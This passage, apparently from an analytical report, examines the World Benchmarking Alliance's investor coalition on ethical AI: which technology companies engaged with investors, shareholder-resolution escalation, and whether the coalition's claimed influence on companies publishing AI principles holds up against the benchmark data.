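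Consumer-facing companies were the least responsive. Uber kept up an active dialogue, but its Chinese rival DiDi did not, and none of the three streaming and entertainment companies replied. Platform companies based outside the United States, such as Alibaba and Tencent, were generally more responsive than American ones.

### Microsoft and the other giants

Among the largest US companies, only Microsoft shared detailed information and gave investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. The other American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, only acknowledged the investors' letters. Some of the biggest technology companies had ignored the coalition for three years, and investors thought others had become less willing to talk. A few large chip and hardware companies broke off contact after a productive first conversation in 2024.

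The Alliance doesn't say why some companies avoided dialogue. One reason may be that investors have little power over some of them. Makinde and Lee (2026), in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describe dual-class shares as a significant barrier at many large technology companies. At Alphabet and Meta, these shares give the founders extra votes, so other shareholders can rarely outvote them. This can't be the only reason, because Amazon, Apple and Nvidia also avoided dialogue and don't have dual-class shares.

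A company's size probably affects how easily investors can engage it. According to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), the asset manager Federated Hermes focuses its AI engagement on small and medium-sized software companies, partly because their managers are easier to reach. The coalition has chosen very large companies, which are some of the hardest to engage.

### Investors or researchers?

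The annex shows that 34 companies responded to both the coalition's investors and the researchers who compile the benchmark, 18 only to the investors, 16 only to the researchers and nine to neither. Half of those that answered only the investors make chips or other hardware. The companies that answered only the researchers, which include Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, had about twice the average revenue of those that answered only the investors, though the World Benchmarking Alliance notes that a few hyperscalers account for most of the difference.

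Investors talk to a company confidentially and frame their questions around shareholders' interests, which may suit a chip maker that is unsure what to disclose. Researchers publish a score, and a company that answers them can correct mistakes before the score is public. A large company with a reputation to protect has good reason to answer even if it doesn't want a longer conversation.

The comparison is uneven, however, because a company counts as having answered the researchers if it gave feedback on any part of the benchmark between 2022 and 2025, including parts unrelated to AI. Meta's mark in that column therefore doesn't show that it was willing to discuss AI.

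The main text gives counts of 17 companies that answered only investors and 19 that answered only researchers, which also differ from those in the annex. The figure of 19 would fit if the Alliance had treated Alphabet, Amazon and Grab as unresponsive to investors when it wrote the text, but this is a guess. The Alliance's annual report praises ASML, TSMC and Micron for responding to the benchmark, but the annex shows that they answered only investors.

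### What happens when a company refuses to talk?

In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance calls for "smart escalation strategies" and suggests three: holding formal dialogue with the board, publicly naming companies that don't respond, and filing shareholder resolutions. It would reserve resolutions for cases where an influential company discloses little and there is clear evidence of risk or harm.

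The World Benchmarking Alliance's annex of December 2025 was the first public list of which companies had replied to investors. It gives Alphabet and Amazon the same mark as Microsoft, so it puts little pressure on those two, which were among the companies investors most wanted to reach. In January 2026 the Alliance named ASML, Oracle, SK Hynix, TSMC, Spotify and Uber as major companies without public AI principles, and added that some of them had persistently ignored investors. It did not say which, though of the six, only Oracle and Spotify have no response to investors in the annex.

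Neither progress report mentions a shareholder resolution in the coalition's name. The Alliance isn't a shareholder and gives no voting advice, so a resolution has to come from members acting for themselves or their clients. SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that represents investors, has filed several. In 2024 it withdrew a proposal at the American health company UnitedHealth after the company agreed to report on its ethical guidelines, oversight and complaints procedures for AI. SHARE presented this as one of many such engagements it expected to support after joining the coalition. But UnitedHealth is not among the companies in the annex, so SHARE secured this agreement outside the coalition's own programme.

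SHARE's campaign at Alphabet was closer to the coalition's requests. SHARE asked for an independent human rights impact assessment of the company's AI-driven advertising, and it filed the proposal three years in a row, according to Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks*. Makinde and Lee report that in 2025 the proposal won 14.3% of all votes but 37.7% of the independent vote. SHARE began the campaign before it joined the coalition in the second phase, so the campaign doesn't show that the coalition had decided to escalate.

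Investors outside the coalition have filed shareholder resolutions at companies that ignored the coalition. Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI-related proposals in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Netflix and Apple to report on their use of AI, and its proposals won 43.3% and 37.5% of the vote, respectively. Such proposals are usually not binding, but according to SHARE, Apple's chief executive promised better disclosure after the vote. The AFL-CIO also withdrew a proposal at Comcast after reaching an agreement with the company. These cases suggest that a resolution can get a response where letters have failed, particularly at companies without a controlling shareholder.

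Investors can also sell or refuse to buy a company's shares. Storebrand Asset Management has excluded PDD Holdings, the owner of Temu and Pinduoduo, over the risk of human rights violations. Pinduoduo did not respond to the coalition or the benchmark, but Storebrand did not mention AI in its brief exclusion notice.

### Why investors are cautious

Investors face more resistance in the United States, where most of the companies that avoid them are based. Majority Action, an American group that campaigns on shareholder voting, blames narrow interpretations of investors' duties to their clients, political scrutiny of environmental and social investing, and the lack of federal rules on AI. It found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers explicitly mentions AI in its voting policy. Without support from such large investors, a shareholder resolution has little chance of winning a majority.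 The coalition's European members work under rules that more clearly allow them to consider social harm.

Filing resolutions has also become less predictable. A US company that wants to leave a proposal off the ballot normally asks staff at the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whether they would object. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC decided not to review these requests in the 2026 season, so companies had to make more of these decisions without its guidance. The number of proposals on social issues at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell between 2024 and 2026, as part of a wider decline.

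The coalition has not set out a formal escalation procedure since its December 2025 report. In its annual report of March 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance promised to strengthen accountability, reach more regions and train more investors, but it didn't say what members should do about companies that refuse to talk. The Alliance also has fewer staff to support members, as 49 employees left in 2025 after a sharp fall in funding, and it dissolved its sector teams. It still hopes to extend its research on AI from technology companies to all 2,000 companies it assesses, if it can find the money.

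Individual members have continued to press Alphabet. In May 2026, SHARE (2026) announced that it, Parnassus Investments (another coalition member) and the Danish pension fund PFA had filed a new proposal. They argued that Alphabet's board had removed clear responsibility for overseeing AI, and asked the board to add this responsibility to its audit committee's charter. This would have cost the company far less than an independent impact assessment, but the proposal won only about 3.7% of the vote.

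## Did the targeted companies change, and was the coalition the cause?

Large technology companies disclose more about how they govern AI than they did when the coalition launched, and some probably acted sooner because investors asked. The coalition's main claim is that 19 of its first 44 targets published AI principles, but that number looks too high. Also, no one has separated the investors' influence from the other pressures that pushed companies in the same direction after 2022.

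### What changed across the benchmark

The table shows how many of the 200 benchmarked companies met each request, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2023 report, 2024 data release and January 2026 results.

| Request | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Principles that include human rights | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Governance | 19 had an AI ethics committee | 41 had one | 24 passed a stricter test |
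| Explains implementation | 8 | 29 | No separate count |
| Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) on AI | 6 | 16 | 0 passed a much stricter test |

Only the figures on principles are roughly comparable across all three years, and they show a slowdown. Nineteen companies published principles for the first time in 2024, but only nine did so in 2025. Adding those nine to the 71 companies counted in 2024 gives 80, but the Alliance's total is 77, and it doesn't explain the gap. The gap probably arises because the 2026 test, as Wikirate records it, requires a company to have its own group-wide principles. Five of the 71 companies counted in 2024 had endorsed principles that someone else wrote, and removing three of them would account for the difference.

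The number of companies that passed the governance test fell from 41 in 2024 to 24 in 2026, but the test became stricter. In 2024 a company needed only a committee, while in 2026 it also had to explain how it applies its principles from development to use and disclose that it consults outsiders about AI risks, according to Wikirate's copy of the research guidance. Only 29 companies explained how they applied their principles at all in 2024, so probably no more than 29 would have passed the 2026 test that year. Under the 2026 test, the number passing could therefore have either fallen or risen slightly.

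The changes between 2023 and 2024 are easier to interpret, because researchers asked the same questions in both years. The number of companies with committees more than doubled, and the number explaining implementation more than tripled. But the share of principles that mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%, and it was still 53% in 2026.

### Why no company passed on impact assessments

The 2026 test was stricter, so the drop from 16 companies to none doesn't mean that companies stopped assessing their AI. In 2023 and 2024 researchers asked only whether a company carried out AI-focused HRIAs, while the 2026 test also requires details of each one. Wikirate still records only a yes or no, so a company that publishes most of these details gets the same result as one that publishes nothing.

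It is also hard to check which companies passed the easier test. In the 2023 report, the last column of the company table is labelled as showing which companies conduct AI-focused HRIAs, but it has eight positive answers, while the text counts six. The headings appear to be one column out, because the totals match the text only if the last column shows which companies explain implementation. That would leave no column for HRIAs. Readers can identify only three of the six companies, Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica, because they received full marks.

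At the top of its January article on the 2026 result, the World Benchmarking Alliance wrote that none of the companies disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments (HRIAs). *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*, in the trade publication Sustainable Investor, repeated the claim. The claim is wrong, because Microsoft published the findings of its Foley Hoag assessment in 2023. The Alliance had itself praised Microsoft for those detailed findings a month before its January article.

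Further down, the article says that no company showed that it conducts *comprehensive* assessments, and that Microsoft's comes close. This narrower claim is consistent with the evidence, since Foley Hoag's assessment was a one-off study of certain products and the 2026 test requires monitoring throughout a system's life. The Alliance doesn't say which parts of the test Microsoft failed.

### Did 19 of the 44 companies publish their first principles?

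In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance says that 19 of the 44 companies on the first list published their first AI principles within a year and a half. The figure of 19 seems to come from the 2023 report, where it referred instead to the increase in the number of companies with principles, from 33 in the 2021 benchmark to 52 in September 2023.

Only 14 of those 19 companies were in the 2021 benchmark. The other five (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic) joined in 2023. Investors chose the 44 from the 2021 benchmark, so these five can't have been on the first list. By the Alliance's own figures, at most 14 of the 44 (32%) had therefore published their first principles by September 2023. The Alliance also dates the principles of four of the five added companies, all except Panasonic, to 2021, before the coalition existed.

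Even 14 may be too high. The Alliance dates only 17 of the 52 sets of principles to 2022 or 2023, and 11 of those 17 companies are in its 2025 annex of companies that investors approached: Alibaba, Baidu, eBay, Infineon, KPN, Nokia, Palantir, SoftBank, Spark New Zealand, Twilio and Verizon. If all 11 were on the first list, the success rate was 25% rather than 43%. According to the annex, eBay, SoftBank and Twilio never replied to investors, so only eight of the 11 responded.

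These dates are rough, so the total could be too high or too low. They give only the year, so a document from 2022 may be older than the coalition, which launched that September. Some documents may also be revisions of earlier principles, since the Alliance dates 16 sets from companies in the 2021 benchmark to 2022 or 2023 but counts only 14 as new. But researchers may have missed principles that came out late in 2021. Intel, Meta, Nvidia, SK Telecom and Tencent, all in the annex, have principles from that year. Counting them would raise the total to 16, which is still short of 19, and would credit the coalition with documents published before it began.

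The claim might be correct if the count ended later. A year and a half from the launch is about March 2024, although PRI's award text repeats the figure of 19 and ends the first phase in September 2023. Nineteen more benchmarked companies published principles between September 2023 and September 2024. For the count to rise from 11 to 19, eight of them would have to be among the 44 and have published by about March 2024. This is possible, but the Alliance has not named the 19 companies it counts.

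### Evidence that investors made a difference

The Alliance has scored 100 of the companies since 2020. It reports that 14 of them had principles in the 2020 benchmark, 15 in 2021 and 30 by early 2023. Its earlier summary, *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour*, puts the last increase at 14 rather than 15 and says only that the increase coincided with the investors' work.

Much of the increase probably came too early for investors to have caused it. The 2023 benchmark came out in March, about six months after the coalition's launch, and a large company could easily need longer than that to draft principles, consult its lawyers and get board approval. Investors are more likely to have sped up work on documents that companies had already started.

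Some companies have told the coalition privately that its pressure prompted or accelerated their decision to publish. This is the most direct evidence of influence, and it is plausible, since a letter from several large shareholders could help staff who already want to publish. But the Alliance doesn't say which companies or how many, and companies have an obvious reason to flatter their shareholders.

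The World Benchmarking Alliance names the nine companies that first published principles in 2025, which allows a rough comparison between companies that were approached and companies that were not. Six are in the annex of approached companies: Analog Devices, HCL, Logitech, MTN, ServiceNow and Tele2. The other three are Digital Realty Trust, e& and Kyocera. The table combines these names with the annex and the 2023 list of companies with principles, on the assumption that the benchmark's membership has barely changed.

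| | Approached by investors | Not approached |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the benchmark | 77 | 123 |
| Had no principles in September 2023 | 47 | 101 |
| First published principles in 2025 | 6 (13% of 47) | 3 (3% of 101) |

Some of the companies in the middle row published in 2024, so they could not publish for the first time in 2025. Even if all 19 of the new publishers in 2024 belong in the right-hand column, excluding them raises the rate there only to about 4%.

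This comparison is more favourable to the coalition than the count of 19 in 44, but still weak evidence. It depends on nine companies, and two of the six in the left-hand column, Analog Devices and MTN, never replied to investors. The companies investors approached also differed from the others to begin with, because investors mostly chose companies they already owned.

### Other explanations

ChatGPT came out about two months after the coalition's launch, and customers, employees and journalists soon began to ask companies how they controlled AI. A company might well have published AI principles in 2023 even if no investor had asked it to.

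Regulation was advancing at the same time. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the EU AI Act in June 2023, and China brought in rules for generative AI that year. A company preparing for the Act needs internal rules, which it can then summarise in public with little extra work. The World Benchmarking Alliance calls regulation a powerful influence on companies and warns that weaker rules in the United States and Europe could abruptly halt progress.

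Some companies would probably have published AI principles without the coalition. Cisco, SoftBank and Spark New Zealand took part in its launch event and published their principles afterwards, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, but companies that agree to appear at an event about ethical AI are likely to be working on the subject already. SoftBank never replied to the investors, so it is hard to attribute its principles to their meetings with companies.

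The timing of later changes isn't clear evidence that the coalition caused them either. Committees and accounts of implementation became much more common between September 2023 and September 2024, but investors published their broader requests only in February 2024, and the second phase of engagement began several months later. Few companies could have created a committee in response by September. Investors had asked about governance in their earlier meetings, so they may have had some effect, but probably not enough to explain most of the increase.

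The number of companies publishing principles for the first time then halved, just as investors were approaching far more companies. This is some evidence against investors being the main cause of new principles. But the most willing companies had probably published already, and investors were now also asking for harder things, which could explain the drop.

The Alliance concludes in its 2025 report that the growth in disclosure since 2022 "demonstrates the coalition's effectiveness". Earlier in the report, it claims only a "clear and consistent correlation" between the companies investors chose and those that published. The evidence supports that correlation but doesn't show that the coalition caused the growth.

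### What would a fair comparison require?

A fair test would begin with the companies that had no AI principles in the 2021 benchmark. The Alliance would have to name the 44 companies and give the date investors first contacted each. Researchers could then match each one with a similar company that investors had not contacted. Each pair should be similar in industry, size, home country and exposure to new AI laws, and ideally in how many coalition members owned their shares. Researchers would also check whether both groups were publishing principles at the same rate before September 2022. If they were, and the contacted companies then pulled ahead, the case that the coalition caused the change would be much stronger.

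The Alliance wrote to all 130 companies in the original pool, which complicates any comparison between those that investors approached and those they didn't. Imitation can also make the coalition look less effective than it was. If investors persuade one chip maker to publish and a rival copies it, the rival counts as an unapproached company that changed by itself.

The coalition could have avoided some of these problems by approaching companies in random order. Investors couldn't contact every company at once, so those still waiting would have served as a comparison group. Investors could still do this with the companies they haven't yet contacted. But if they keep their pledge to extend their efforts to all 200 companies and don't stagger the contacts, no comparison group will remain.

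Much of the necessary data already exists. Wikirate's *DIB-D.02* has ethical AI scores for all 200 companies, although researchers would need to rescore older disclosures under the 2026 rules to track governance and HRIAs over time. The coalition also has records from its first phase, when investors asked companies whether they were already preparing a public commitment. Even anonymous totals of the answers would show how many companies had started before investors contacted them.

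### Independent evaluation and awards

Nearly all the evidence on the coalition's results comes from the Alliance or its members. The main outside assessment is Ploeg, Goburdhun and colleagues' *External Evaluation of the World Benchmarking Alliance* (2023), published by the consultancy Technopolis Group. It covers the whole organisation and appeared when the coalition was little more than a year old. In its response, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2024) said that its coalitions seemed "particularly effective" as a form of engagement, but acknowledged that the evaluators could not independently verify that its work had directly caused any specific change in a company's practices.

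The coalition won two awards in 2025. PRI gave it a human rights award in September, and the International Corporate Governance Network gave it an award for excellence in stewardship in December. The awards show that others in responsible investment admire the coalition, but neither award involved testing whether it had caused companies to change. A guest contributor wrote PRI's case study of the coalition, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent PRI's views.

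PRI published the judges' comments, which were mixed on results. Hao Liang praised "tangible outcomes already achieved". Tina Mavraki called the coalition a "fantastic human rights initiative" overall, but wrote that its success in getting investors to ask companies the right and difficult questions "remains to be seen". She suggested that it report how deeply companies had adopted its requests, as well as how many companies were involved.
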